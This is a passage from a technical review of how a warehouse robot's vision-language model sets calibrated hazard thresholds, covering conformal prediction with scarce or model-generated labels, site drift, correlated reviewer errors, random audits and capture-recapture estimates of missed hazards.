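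Zhou and colleagues say the method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train from very few labels. The first version's guarantee is also an average over all cases, so in a warehouse it would have the same weakness as any threshold calibrated on mostly harmless scenes. An operator could fix this by setting q from only the real hazards in the second part. But if 200 labelled candidates include 30 real hazards, an even split leaves about 15 for calibration, fewer than the 19 needed.

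### Labels for each type of hazard

A single threshold for all hazards can hide a type that the VLM regularly misses. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels it takes to meet the target for each of K classes at once. Their method gives every class a finite threshold if each has at least

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

labels, rounded up, where δ is the permitted chance that any of the thresholds fails its target. For the 60 classes in one of their experiments, with α = 10% and δ = 5%, this is 74 labels per class. A warehouse with five types of hazard, α = 5% and δ = 5% would need 104 of each, or 520 in total. For a single type the formula gives 72, somewhat more than the earlier minimum of 59, because it uses only half of δ.

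Thresholds at this minimum are still very cautious. With 79 labels per class in the 60-class experiment, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the error in a threshold takes about four times as many.

If labels come from ordinary operation, the main difficulty is rare hazard types. If chemical spills make up 1% of hazards, collecting 104 of them means marking about 10,400 hazards, which would take 104 days in the running example. A fixed rule that the robot avoids every place where the VLM lists a possible chemical spill, however unlikely, is more practical. This rule needs no labels, but it doesn't guarantee a miss rate, since the VLM may not list the spill at all.

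### Staged hazards

The quickest way to collect 19 spills is to stage them, but whoever pours them will probably choose a clean, open floor in good light, so the VLM will find them easily and their scores will be low. Real spills may be harder to see, for example when they are half under a pallet.

The effect on q can be large even if only some of the hazards are staged. Suppose half of the calibration set is staged and every staged hazard scores below q. The 5% of scores above q then all come from the real half, so the robot misses 10% of real hazards. If 80% of the set is staged, it misses 25%.

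Staged hazards can sometimes substitute for real ones. Dixit and colleagues calibrated entirely in simulation, and their threshold still worked in a real room. But they used digital models of real furniture, whose shape is easier to imitate than a thin film of oil. Staff can copy the position, size and lighting of spills from past incidents, and the operator can compare the staged scores with those of the few confirmed real hazards. If the real ones score clearly higher, the staged set should not determine q. It is still useful as a basic test, because a VLM that misses a large puddle in the open will probably miss a small one behind a rack.

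### When people disagree about what is a hazard

Annotators disagree even about ordinary images, as they did in the study by Einbinder and colleagues. They probably disagree more often about hazards that depend on context, for example about whether three cones still close an aisle after someone has moved one aside.

The threshold q depends on the rule for settling disagreements about what counts as a hazard. Suppose three people together mark 100 hazards and agree on 70. If the operator keeps only those 70 and sets q to miss 5% of them, the robot might miss 20% of the other 30, because cases people disagree on are often hard for the VLM too. Its miss rate over all 100 would be 9.5%. Keeping every case that anyone marked raises q and produces more spurious constraints. The right rule depends on what the operator wants the robot to avoid, so the operator should choose it before anyone sees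 the scores.

Plain labeling mistakes can also affect q. If somebody marks a dry, shiny patch as wet, the VLM may rightly give "wet" a low probability, which produces a high score. With 99 hazards, five such mistakes could be enough to set q. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case in which the old model is always right but some of the new labels are randomly wrong. If 10% of the new labels are wrong, the model appears to be right only 90% of the time.

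The opposite mistake, overlooking a hazard, removes a case from the data. Someone who marks hazards from the recorded images has no better view than the VLM and will tend to overlook the same faint puddles, and leaving those cases out makes q too low. A person at the site can touch the floor or ask a worker what the cones are for. It also helps if the people marking hazards can't see the VLM's answers, which might influence theirs.

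Labels written by another model are cheaper but introduce their own errors. Xu, Kamat and Menassa (2025), in *Seeing with Partial Certainty*, calibrated a system that matches descriptions to rooms, using a language model to write the descriptions for both calibration and testing. The resulting guarantee covers that model's descriptions, but people may describe their rooms differently.

### Nights and busy hours

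A tour on a quiet weekday morning doesn't include the night shift, when the lights are dimmed, or the hour before the trucks leave, when people and pallets hide the floor. Suppose 30% of hazards occur at night, and a threshold calibrated on daytime data misses 5% of daytime hazards and 12% of nighttime hazards. The overall miss rate is then 7.1%, but the operator would see only the 5% in the calibration data. Staff may also tidy up if they know a tour is coming.

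The operator can correct this by spreading the recording over shifts and seasons, in proportion to where and when the robot meets hazards. If that is too expensive, even a few night recordings are worth having, as Feldman and colleagues found with drone flights that started in a neglected part of the room. The operator could also set a separate threshold for the night. That would require at least 19 hazards recorded at night, or 59 for 95% confidence.

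### When the calibration set gets old

Ward and colleagues say a calibrated threshold may stop being accurate because of changed surroundings, different operator behaviour, hardware wear or sensor drift. In a warehouse, a new layout or a new brand of warning sign could have the same effect. If 10% of hazards now carry a sign that the VLM misses 60% of the time, and it still misses 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 10.5%.

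If only the VLM has changed, the operator can run the new version on the stored images and recompute q without collecting new labels. A change to the site requires new recordings. The operator can easily schedule these for planned changes, such as moving the racks, but needs some other warning of gradual changes.

The software can detect changes since calibration without labels by comparing the VLM's hazard probabilities from the past week with those it saved at calibration. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, plots the share of probabilities below each value for both periods and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With 1,000 independent values in each period, a gap of more than about 6.1 percentage points would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Repeated images of the same place would cause false alarms, so the software should use one value per place per day.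 Even then, a weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year if nothing changed. Raising the limit to 8.7 points reduces that to about one in 20 years.

An alarm is a reason to collect new labels, but it doesn't show which way to move q. If the VLM's hazard probabilities have fallen, the warehouse may have become cleaner, or the VLM may have stopped recognising spills.

The test can also show no significant change while misses increase. If 3% of the places in the log are real hazards, even a complete change in their scores moves the curve by at most three percentage points. A gap of that size would reach the 5% limit only with about 4,100 values in each period. Hazards that the VLM never lists have no probabilities to compare. Sometimes the meaning of an image changes while the image stays the same. A shiny patch by the loading dock used to be floor polish and is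 now hydraulic oil from a leaking lift, but the VLM still gives it 10%.

Han and colleagues prove that this limit is general. Two sites can produce identical unlabelled data and still need different thresholds, so a method without labels from the new site must either miss its target at one of them or be more cautious than necessary at the other. Assumptions about how the site can change can remove the ambiguity, for example that each type of hazard keeps its distribution of scores and only becomes more or less common. But the unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to tell whether such an assumption is true.

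## Labels supplied by other models, and calibration without labels

An operator who can't pay people to mark hazards could have a second model do it. That model can label every image the robot recorded, including those from uneventful trips that nobody reports on. Its answers are pseudo-labels, which are labels written by a model and used as if they were true. Their value depends on how often the second model overlooks the same hazards as the robot's VLM.

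### An inspector that rebuilds the list of constraints

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns from such labels. The arm keeps a library of written safety rules, the Constraint Space, and a selector picks the rules that apply to each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words. A language encoder then turns the description and the task into one list of numbers, and each rule into another. Two small networks turn the scene's numbers into a boundary and each rule's numbers into a point. The selector picks each rule whose point falls on the positive side of the boundary.

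GPT-5.5 plans the arm's actions from the image, the task and the selected rules. An inspector, a VLM from the Qwen family, then checks the plan. If the inspector finds the plan unsafe, it writes a corrected plan and a complete new list of the rules that apply, and GPT-5.5 plans again with that list. After three failed checks, the robot calls a person. GPT-5.5 also reviews the inspector's corrections, and only those it approves are used to update the selector, fine-tune the inspector and add new rules to the library.

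Suppose the selector picked rules about a laptop and a hot plate, and the inspector's list contains the laptop and a pair of scissors. The selector then receives these labels:

| Rule | Selected at first | On the inspector's list | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Move the scissors first | No | Yes | Positive |
| Keep away from the hot plate | Yes | No | Negative |
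| Every other rule in the library | No | No | None |

Leaving the last group unlabelled is sensible, because both models may have overlooked a rule that applies. A negative label there would repeat the mistake of treating a lack of feedback as success. But if the hot plate really is on, and the inspector mistakenly drops that rule with the reviewer's approval, the selector learns to drop a rule it had right. The inspector's own training is more exposed to such errors, because plans that pass verification become examples of plans to pass, so the inspector can learn to keep overlooking a hazard it missed once.

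Wu and colleagues tested the selector on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from. It found 37% of the rules that human annotators had marked as applicable, compared with 24% for a method that picked the same number of rules by similarity of meaning. The inspector did much better. In 390 checks on new scenes, it correctly passed or failed plans 90.0% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the model. These figures don't separate unsafe plans that the inspector passed from safe plans that it rejected.

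To test learning during use, Wu and colleagues ran 50 scenes in five batches of ten, with updates after each batch. The share of applicable rules that the selector found went from 0% to 21%, 46%, 44% and then 23%. A person judged the final plan safe and complete in three, four, two, two and then five of the ten scenes per batch. The researchers attribute the swings to differences in difficulty between batches. With only ten scenes per batch, the rise from three to five could easily be due to chance.

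None of these results measures calibration. The selector gives each rule a score between 0 and 1, but the system always uses a cutoff of 0.5 and has no target miss rate. Nobody checked whether rules with a score of 0.8 apply 80% of the time. The paper also doesn't report how often the reviewer approved a wrong correction, which an operator would need to know before using such labels to set q.

### Calibrating on the model's own answers

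Pseudo-calibration uses the robot's own VLM, rather than a second model, to label each image from the new site. Each label is the answer to which the VLM assigns the highest probability, and the operator runs split conformal prediction as if these labels were true.

Suppose the calibration set consists of nine real hazards and the target miss rate is 10%, so q is the largest of the nine scores. The VLM gives seven of the hazards a probability of at least 70%, and it gives the other two 30% and 10%. With true labels, the hazard at 10% has the largest score, 0.90, so q = 0.90 and the robot imposes a constraint whenever the VLM gives a hazard a probability of at least 10%.

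Without true labels, the VLM labels the last two places "no hazard". It gave that answer probabilities of 70% and 90%, so the scores are 0.30 and 0.10. The largest of the nine scores is then at most 0.30, so the robot imposes a constraint only where the VLM gives a hazard a probability of 70% or more, and it misses both hazards. The more confident the VLM is when it misses a hazard, the lower the score from that hazard.

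More images don't help. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so no pseudo-label can score above 0.5, and a finite q can't exceed 0.5 either. The robot will therefore miss every hazard that the VLM rates below 50%.

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, prove that calibrating with predicted labels still gives coverage of at least 1 − α − β, where 1 − α is the target coverage and β is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Their example model classifies people by sex and weight class from their height and weight, and is right 88.7% of the time. With a 95% target, coverage was 95.1% with true labels and 86.8% with predicted ones, above the bound of 83.7%. In one case, the model gave the true class a probability of 26.4% and a wrong class 62.5%. The prediction set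 included both classes when calibrated with true labels, but only the wrong class when calibrated with predicted ones.

The bound averages over all scenes, so it guarantees little about rare hazards. If 3% of scenes contain hazards, a VLM that always answers "no hazard" has a β of only 3%, and the bound still guarantees 92% coverage.

### A bound for a changed site, and two corrections

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, consider a model with labelled data from an old site and only unlabelled images from a new one. They prove that

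coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Kρ

L is the classifier's loss at the old site. An image adds 1 to the loss if the model gets it wrong, 0 if the right answer leads by a clear margin, and a value in between if it leads narrowly. The shift ρ is the average distance between images of the same class at the two sites, and K limits how much the model's margin can change per unit of distance. With α = 5%, L = 10% and Kρ = 8%, the bound guarantees 77% coverage. It also assumes that each class is equally common at both sites, so a wet week with more spills would need a further allowance.

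The first correction adds a fixed slack τ to the threshold. This can lower the bound's loss term to H/(1 + τ/2), where H is a related loss at the new site. But H is unknown without labels from that site, and Siahkali and colleagues used true labels to choose τ in their demonstration.

The second correction, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, keeps the predicted label where the VLM is confident and draws a random label where it is uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. Labelled data from the old site determine how uncertain the VLM must be before the software draws a random label. Coverage can't fall below that of plain pseudo-calibration. But a puddle that the VLM confidently labels dry keeps that wrong label, so the correction catches the error only if the VLM is uncertain about enough other images.

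The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR), with changes in contrast and brightness, small shifts in position and added noise. The coverage target was 80%.

| Images and size of change | Old threshold | Plain pseudo-calibration | Source-tuned | Average set size, source-tuned | Average set size, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72% | 78% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
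| MNIST, strong | 24% | 33% | 53% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% | 70% | 90% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30% | 29% | 78% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% | 42% | 93% | 15 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 56% | 26% | 86% | 25 | 17 |

On the CIFAR images, plain pseudo-calibration did worse than keeping the old threshold. The source-tuned version usually came close to or exceeded the target coverage, but not on strongly altered digits, and its sets were often larger than necessary. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 classes and a 90% target, it reached 99% coverage with an average of 508 classes per set, which would leave a robot too uncertain to move much.

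### Estimating lost coverage with optimal transport

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled images to limit how much coverage can fall when the site changes. Without a label, the score of an image's true answer is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives to the possible answers.

Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of scores as the smallest average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match the other. The simpler of the paper's two label-free bounds is

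average change in coverage ≤ ½ M (D₁ + D₂ + R)

The left side averages over all values of α from 0 to 1. D₁ and D₂ are the distances from the old calibration scores to the lowest and highest scores at the new site. R is the difference between the averages of the lowest and highest scores, and M is the peak density of the old scores.

For hazards, this range is widest where the VLM is most confident. If the VLM gives a patch a 10% chance of being wet, the true score is 0.90 if wet and 0.10 if dry. If the VLM gives every place either 10% or 90%, R is 0.8, D₁ and D₂ add up to at least 0.8, and M is at least 1. The bound is then at least 80 percentage points, although the average change can't exceed 50. The paper's other bound is always tighter, but it also averages over all scenes instead of isolating the hazards.

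The bound is more useful for reweighting the old calibration cases. The software chooses the weights that minimize the bound, then recomputes the threshold. Correia and Louizos tested this with 300 labelled old images and 300 unlabelled new ones. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with a 90% target, coverage rose from 79.6% to 85.2%. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet images, it rose from 30% to 75%, but the average prediction set grew from 3 classes to 151.

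The method makes no assumption about how the site has changed, but the true answer must be among those the model scored, which is not the case for a hazard that the VLM never lists. A variant with a narrower range reached 88.2% on the wildlife images. This variant assumes that the scores of the true answers are, overall, no higher than those of randomly chosen answers, which is false for a group of hazards that the model confidently overlooked. Correia and Louizos also warn that reweighting can reduce coverage if the site has hardly changed, so an operator should test for a change first.

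### Whether a second model overlooks the same hazards

A separate reviewer can correct the robot's VLM only where their errors differ. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On one benchmark, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters.

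Suppose the robot's VLM and a reviewer each miss 10% of hazards. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would overlook 10% of the robot's misses. With a correlation of 0.53, both miss

0.10² + 0.53 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.8%

of all hazards, so the reviewer overlooks 58% of the robot's misses. It then works like a workforce with a reporting rate of d = 0.42. If its labels drive the online update and it makes no false reports, the miss rate settles at 0.05/0.42, or about 12%, instead of 5%.

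Text-only models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because shared errors counted as correct. An operator who used a reviewer to estimate the robot's miss rate would probably underestimate it for the same reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

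Adding more reviewers may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one of them was right. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Part of the cause may be how VLMs use images. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the answer probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of the images, and six models tended to ignore the blur on the same images. The models' own image encoders usually registered the blur, but this had little effect on the answer. On several images, three models gave the same kind of wrong answer, each with a probability above 99%. Ignoring the blur wasn't always associated with error, though, and on one benchmark the relationship was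 sometimes reversed.

Models are particularly poor at checking their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small VLMs check their own answers about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error 79% of the time. After five rounds of checking and revising, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted. The models accepted a much smaller share of wrong answers on everyday images.

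This is a concern for the Constraint Space system, in which GPT-5.5 describes the scene, writes the plan and reviews the corrections. The inspector comes from a different model family, which should help. But if GPT-5.5 overlooks the scissors in all three roles, it may reject the inspector's correction as unnecessary.

None of these studies measured how often two models overlook the same physical hazard. The closest evidence comes from *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test in simulated homes where the VLMs flagged the obvious hazards but overlooked most of the others, especially objects that might fall and dangers to children. Reviewers that overlooked the same types of hazard would leave them out of the calibration data.

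### Stronger models, other sensors and more time

A stronger reviewer can help even if its errors coincide with the robot's. If the robot misses 10% of hazards and the reviewer misses 2%, the reviewer can overlook at most a fifth of the robot's misses. Such a difference is realistic because a robot's onboard model has to be small and fast, while a reviewer can run overnight on a large computer.

The evidence mostly supports getting labels from a strong model of another family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that weaker models' mathematical errors were easier to catch. For hazards, *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) reports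 that newer VLMs did better but cost several times as much. However, *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests the detection of unsafe actions, found that larger models weren't reliably better and that the best ones raised many false alarms.

No reviewer can find a hazard that the image doesn't show. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o found 18 of 19 staged hazards and missed only a cylinder hidden behind another object. A second sensor or a later view might have revealed it.

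Sensors can fail together too. Radar still measures distance when sunlight blinds a camera, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not be enough when the same cause degrades several sensors or a software fault corrupts the data before the system combines it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that different data sources didn't guarantee independent errors in early experiments with neural networks that viewed digits from different directions. A laser scanner can also detect a row of cones without indicating that the aisle is closed.

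More viewing time has worked well for finding solid objects. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) labelled parked cars and other static objects using a whole recording, including frames from after the moment being labelled. Its boxes were accurate enough 82% of the time, compared with 78% when it used only past frames. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) extends an object's track backwards, so a late detection can label earlier frames, and *TravSUITE* (2026) uses later observations to label terrain that a robot saw earlier. A warehouse could similarly label a robot's earlier views of a pallet truck once the robot has seen it from the side.

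Some hazards are hard to label even with a full recording. The labels in *DetZero* (2023) were better than those of average human annotators but still left out some distant pedestrians. Clear oil may look like polished concrete from every angle, and a robot that goes around a suspected spill never gets a close view of it.

The question the reviewer is asked also matters. Jin and colleagues had a model turn the difference between two competing answers into a specific visual check, which a fresh session answered without seeing either answer. For a patch on the floor, the check might be whether it has a sharp edge or reflects the ceiling lights. In their trial, this method overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

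An operator can measure how much the errors overlap by running the reviewer on a tour that people have labelled. If the robot missed 10 of 100 hazards and the reviewer caught 4 of those 10, the estimate of d is 40%. But with only ten misses, a 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 12% to 74%.

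## Checking randomly chosen judgments, and using the checks to correct biased reports

Workers, near-miss triggers and reviewer models all find some kinds of missed hazards more often than others. An audit instead uses software to pick judgments at random, with a probability the operator set in advance, and a person finds out the truth about each one. A faint puddle that nobody noticed is then as likely to be checked as one that made the robot skid.

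### Why random selection removes the bias

Suppose the warehouse robot judges 500 places a day, 100 of which contain a real hazard, and an inspector checks each judgment with probability p = 10%. If the robot misses 20 hazards in a day, the inspector finds two of them on average, and multiplying by ten gives the right total.

Judgments don't all need the same probability of being checked. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) notes that favouring some cases for labelling introduces selection bias, and corrects it with inverse-probability weighting, which it credits to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). If a judgment had probability p of being checked, a miss found there counts as 1/p misses. Each miss then adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. Intermittent quantile tracking divides its steps by p for the same reason. The correction fails if some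 places have no chance of a check, or if p is unknown, as it is for volunteered reports.

The software should draw places to check from a list of every stretch of floor the robot crossed or avoided. If the list contains only the VLM's candidate hazards, the audit can't find the hazards the VLM left out. Checks on the avoided places show which constraints were spurious.

Unfinished checks can bring the bias back. Suppose the software selects 300 places, and the inspectors check 240 of them and find 10 misses, or 4.2%. If they skipped the busiest aisles, the miss rate in the other 60 places may be quite different. In the worst case, all 60 are misses, and the true rate in the sample is 23%.

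### A robot that either acts or asks

In August 2026, Skalse and colleagues published OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), an algorithm that sets a threshold using only questions asked at random. For each judgment, the robot either acts or asks, and it learns the true answer only if it asks.

OCPQ chooses from a fixed list of thresholds. The threshold sets how far an answer's probability can fall below that of the most likely answer before the robot ignores it. As with q, a higher threshold is more cautious. If the VLM gives "wet" a probability of 0.15 and "dry" 0.85, the gap for "wet" is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot still allows for "wet" and goes around, but with 0.6 it ignores "wet" and drives across.

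Every threshold has a running total that starts at zero. Each round then has three steps.

1. With probability ε, the robot asks a person for the true answer and makes no judgment of its own.
2. Otherwise, it draws a threshold at random and acts on it. The chance of drawing a threshold is proportional to exp(η × total), where η is a learning rate, so thresholds with higher totals come up more often.
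3. The software updates the totals. If the robot acted, every total rises by 1. If it asked, each total changes by 1 − (1 − R)/ε, where R is the reward that threshold would have earned.

The reward R is 0 if the threshold would have left out the true answer. Otherwise, R is 1 − m(1 − β), where m is the threshold and β is roughly the coverage the operator wants. Covering the true answer therefore matters most, and among thresholds that cover it, a lower one gives a slightly higher reward.

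Dividing by ε is inverse-probability weighting. As an example, we can take 20 rounds with wet patches like the one above, ε = 5%, β = 95% and one question.

| | Total for threshold 0.6 | Total for threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 rounds in which the robot acts | +19 | +19 |
| 1 round in which it asks | −19 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 0 | 19.2 |

A threshold of 0.6 would have missed all 20 patches and earned nothing, while a threshold of 0.8 would have covered them all and earned 0.96 each time, for a total of 19.2. On average, each threshold's total equals the reward it would have earned over all rounds, even for thresholds the robot never used.

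### What OCPQ guarantees

Regret is again relative to the best fixed threshold, but measured here in lost reward. With T rounds, K thresholds, ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3) √(ln K), Skalse and colleagues prove that

expected regret ≤ T^(2/3) (2√(ln K) + 1)

and

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3).

The second result follows from the first. The highest threshold always includes the true answer and earns β in each round, so the best threshold earns at least βT over T rounds. The robot earns at most 1 for a covered round and nothing for a miss or a question. If its total is N below the best threshold's, it must have covered at least βT − N rounds.

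The table gives the guarantee for 32 thresholds. Its last column uses the paper's bound for a single run, which holds with 95% probability.

| Judgments | Expected questions | Coverage shortfall, on average at most | Coverage shortfall in a single run, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 460 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With β = 95%, the guaranteed average coverage is therefore only 73% after 10,000 judgments and 90% after a million. Both bounds hold even if an adversary picks the scenes. Skalse and colleagues also show that no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) when acting reveals nothing.

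OCPQ did much better than this in practice. One test sorted prompts for a language model into a harmless class and 13 kinds of risk. Some prompts were adversarial rewrites, worded to evade a filter, and the classifier was right on only 59% of those. With 64 thresholds and β = 75%, OCPQ covered 72% of the rewrites, although the bound guarantees only about 48%. The researchers also compared OCPQ, using 32 thresholds, with adaptive conformal inference, which received the true answer after every prediction, while OCPQ received about 5% of the answers. At similar coverage, OCPQ's prediction sets were larger, but by a surprisingly small amount.

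Most of the 500 places a day are harmless, so a coverage average over all of them would have the weakness described earlier. The operator can avoid this by ignoring questions about places that turn out to be harmless. When the robot acts, every total rises by the same amount. This doesn't affect the draw, so the software needn't know which of those places were hazardous. The guarantee then covers real hazards, and T is the number of them. At 100 hazards a day, reaching 10,000 takes 100 days and reaching a million takes 27 years. With T at 10,000, the robot would ask about 23 questions a day, four or five of them about real hazards.

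At first, OCPQ draws each of its thresholds, including zero, with equal probability. A warehouse operator could leave out the low ones, since the coverage proof only requires the list to include the highest threshold.

The adaptive version of OCPQ requires more caution to use. It estimates past coverage from the questions and sets the next β to offset any deviation from the target. With a 95% target and 98% coverage so far, it aims for 92% in the next period, so a robot that was too careful in spring could miss more hazards in summer.

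The guarantees also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect what it meets next. A warehouse robot violates this assumption when its threshold changes its route, or when staff start using cones to keep it away. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) allows the system's behaviour to affect later data. But its method needs a verdict on each answer the system gives, such as a thumbs up or down, and the robot doesn't get these verdicts.

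### Correcting the reports

Random checks can also correct a cheaper signal that covers every judgment. Suppose that over six days staff report 30 of the robot's 3,000 judgments as misses, or 1%. An inspector checks 300 judgments chosen at random and finds 12 misses, of which staff had reported three. The reports therefore left out nine misses in 300 checks, and the corrected rate is

1% + 9/300 = 4%

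of all judgments, give or take about two percentage points. If 60 of the 300 places contained a real hazard, the robot misses 4% out of 20%, or one hazard in five. That is four times the target, although staff filed five reports a day, exactly the number at which the simplest update leaves q unchanged.

In general,

corrected rate = average signal over all judgments + average of (truth − signal) over the checked ones.

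A false report among the checked judgments contributes −1 to the last term. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for combining a model's predictions with a few true labels. The method makes no assumptions about how the model produces its predictions, so in the warehouse the signal could equally be a reviewer model's labels, even if that model overlooks the same hazards as the robot's VLM.

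*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robot arms. It simulates many scenes, picks some of them uniformly at random for real trials, and uses the real outcomes to correct the simulated success rate.

The reports improve the precision only modestly. The 300 checks alone would give an estimate of 4% with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and the reports reduce the margin to 1.9. Reaching that margin without the reports would take about 400 checks.

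*PPI++* (2023) points out that a noisy signal can make the estimate worse. Suppose a near-miss trigger fires at 20% of all places and catches half of the misses. Adding it at full weight would widen the margin of error to 4.7 points. *PPI++* therefore multiplies the signal by a weight estimated from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.08, which brings the margin back to 2.2 points.

An operator could instead use the checks to estimate the reporting rate d and divide by it. Three reported misses out of 12 give d = 25%, and 1%/0.25 is again 4%. But the 95% confidence interval for d is about 5% to 57%, so this estimate of the miss rate could be anywhere from under 2% to 18%. Adding the difference is much safer when the checks find only a few misses.

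To choose a new q, the operator needs the miss rate at other thresholds. The log contains the score of every checked hazard, so the software can work out which of these hazards the robot would have missed at each threshold. Reports cover only the thresholds the robot has used. A reviewer model's labels can also be used for other thresholds, and the same correction works for them at each one.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected estimate to detect when a model has become worse. Its monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerance. In tests on images, language-model answers and radio signals, the monitor gave more accurate and timely warnings than earlier methods.

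The guarantee limits false alarms but not how long a real problem can go unnoticed. Averaging over the whole deployment can also delay the alarm. If the miss rate is 5% for 90 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes two weeks to pass 7%.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Even without random checks, an operator may have two incomplete lists of misses, such as staff reports and confirmed near-miss events. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between them to estimate how many misses are on neither list. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) traces the method to the Danish scientist Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord.

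Suppose staff report 20 misses, the near-miss log contains 15, and six are in both. Staff reported six of the 15 logged misses, or 40%. If they report 40% of all misses, there were

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The two lists contain 29 different misses, so about 21 are on neither. Chapman's formula, a correction for small numbers that *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses, gives 47 misses in total, with a 95% interval from 27 to 67. The lower end is too low, because the operator has already confirmed 29 misses.

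Gjertsen and colleagues tested the method on deaths from workplace accidents in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. Pairing the inspectorate's records with the welfare agency's gave an estimate of 265. When the researchers combined four registers, they found 246 deaths. They conclude that the estimates were highly valid, but 246 counts only recorded deaths, so the true total could be higher.

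The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a miss more or less likely to be on the other. Conspicuous hazards break this assumption, because they are more likely both to draw a report and to cause a logged event. The numbers above could come from a warehouse with 100 misses:

| | Misses | Reported | Logged | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous hazards | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5.4 |
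| Faint hazards | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The operator would estimate 50 misses, half the true number. Separate estimates for each row would be right if every count equaled its average value, but the faint row has an expected 0.6 matches, so it will usually contain one match or none, which is too few for a useful estimate.

The opposite bias is also possible. If a worker stops the robot before it slips, the stop puts the miss on one list but prevents the slip that would have put it on the other. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.

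*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because you can't tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. A third source helps less if it is also more likely to include conspicuous hazards.

A random audit makes a much better second list because its selection doesn't depend on what staff noticed. In the earlier example, staff reported 30 misses and the checks found 12, with three appearing in both lists. Capture-recapture gives 30 × 12 / 3 = 120 misses among 3,000 judgments, or 4%, the same as the corrected rate.

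### Labels collected where the model is unsure

If every place is equally likely to be checked, most checks go to places the VLM judged correctly. Instead asking only about places where the VLM is unsure, and adding the answers to the calibration set, can make the threshold wrong even if every answer is right.

Suppose 80% of real hazards have scores below 0.3, 12% between 0.3 and 0.7, and 8% above 0.7. With 100 hazards chosen at random, the 5% target puts q above 0.7. The operator then adds 200 hazards from the middle range, where the VLM was unsure. Only eight of the 300 scores are now above 0.7, so q drops into the middle range and the robot misses about 8.4% of hazards. If only 3% of hazards scored above 0.7, the same 200 labels would make q too high.

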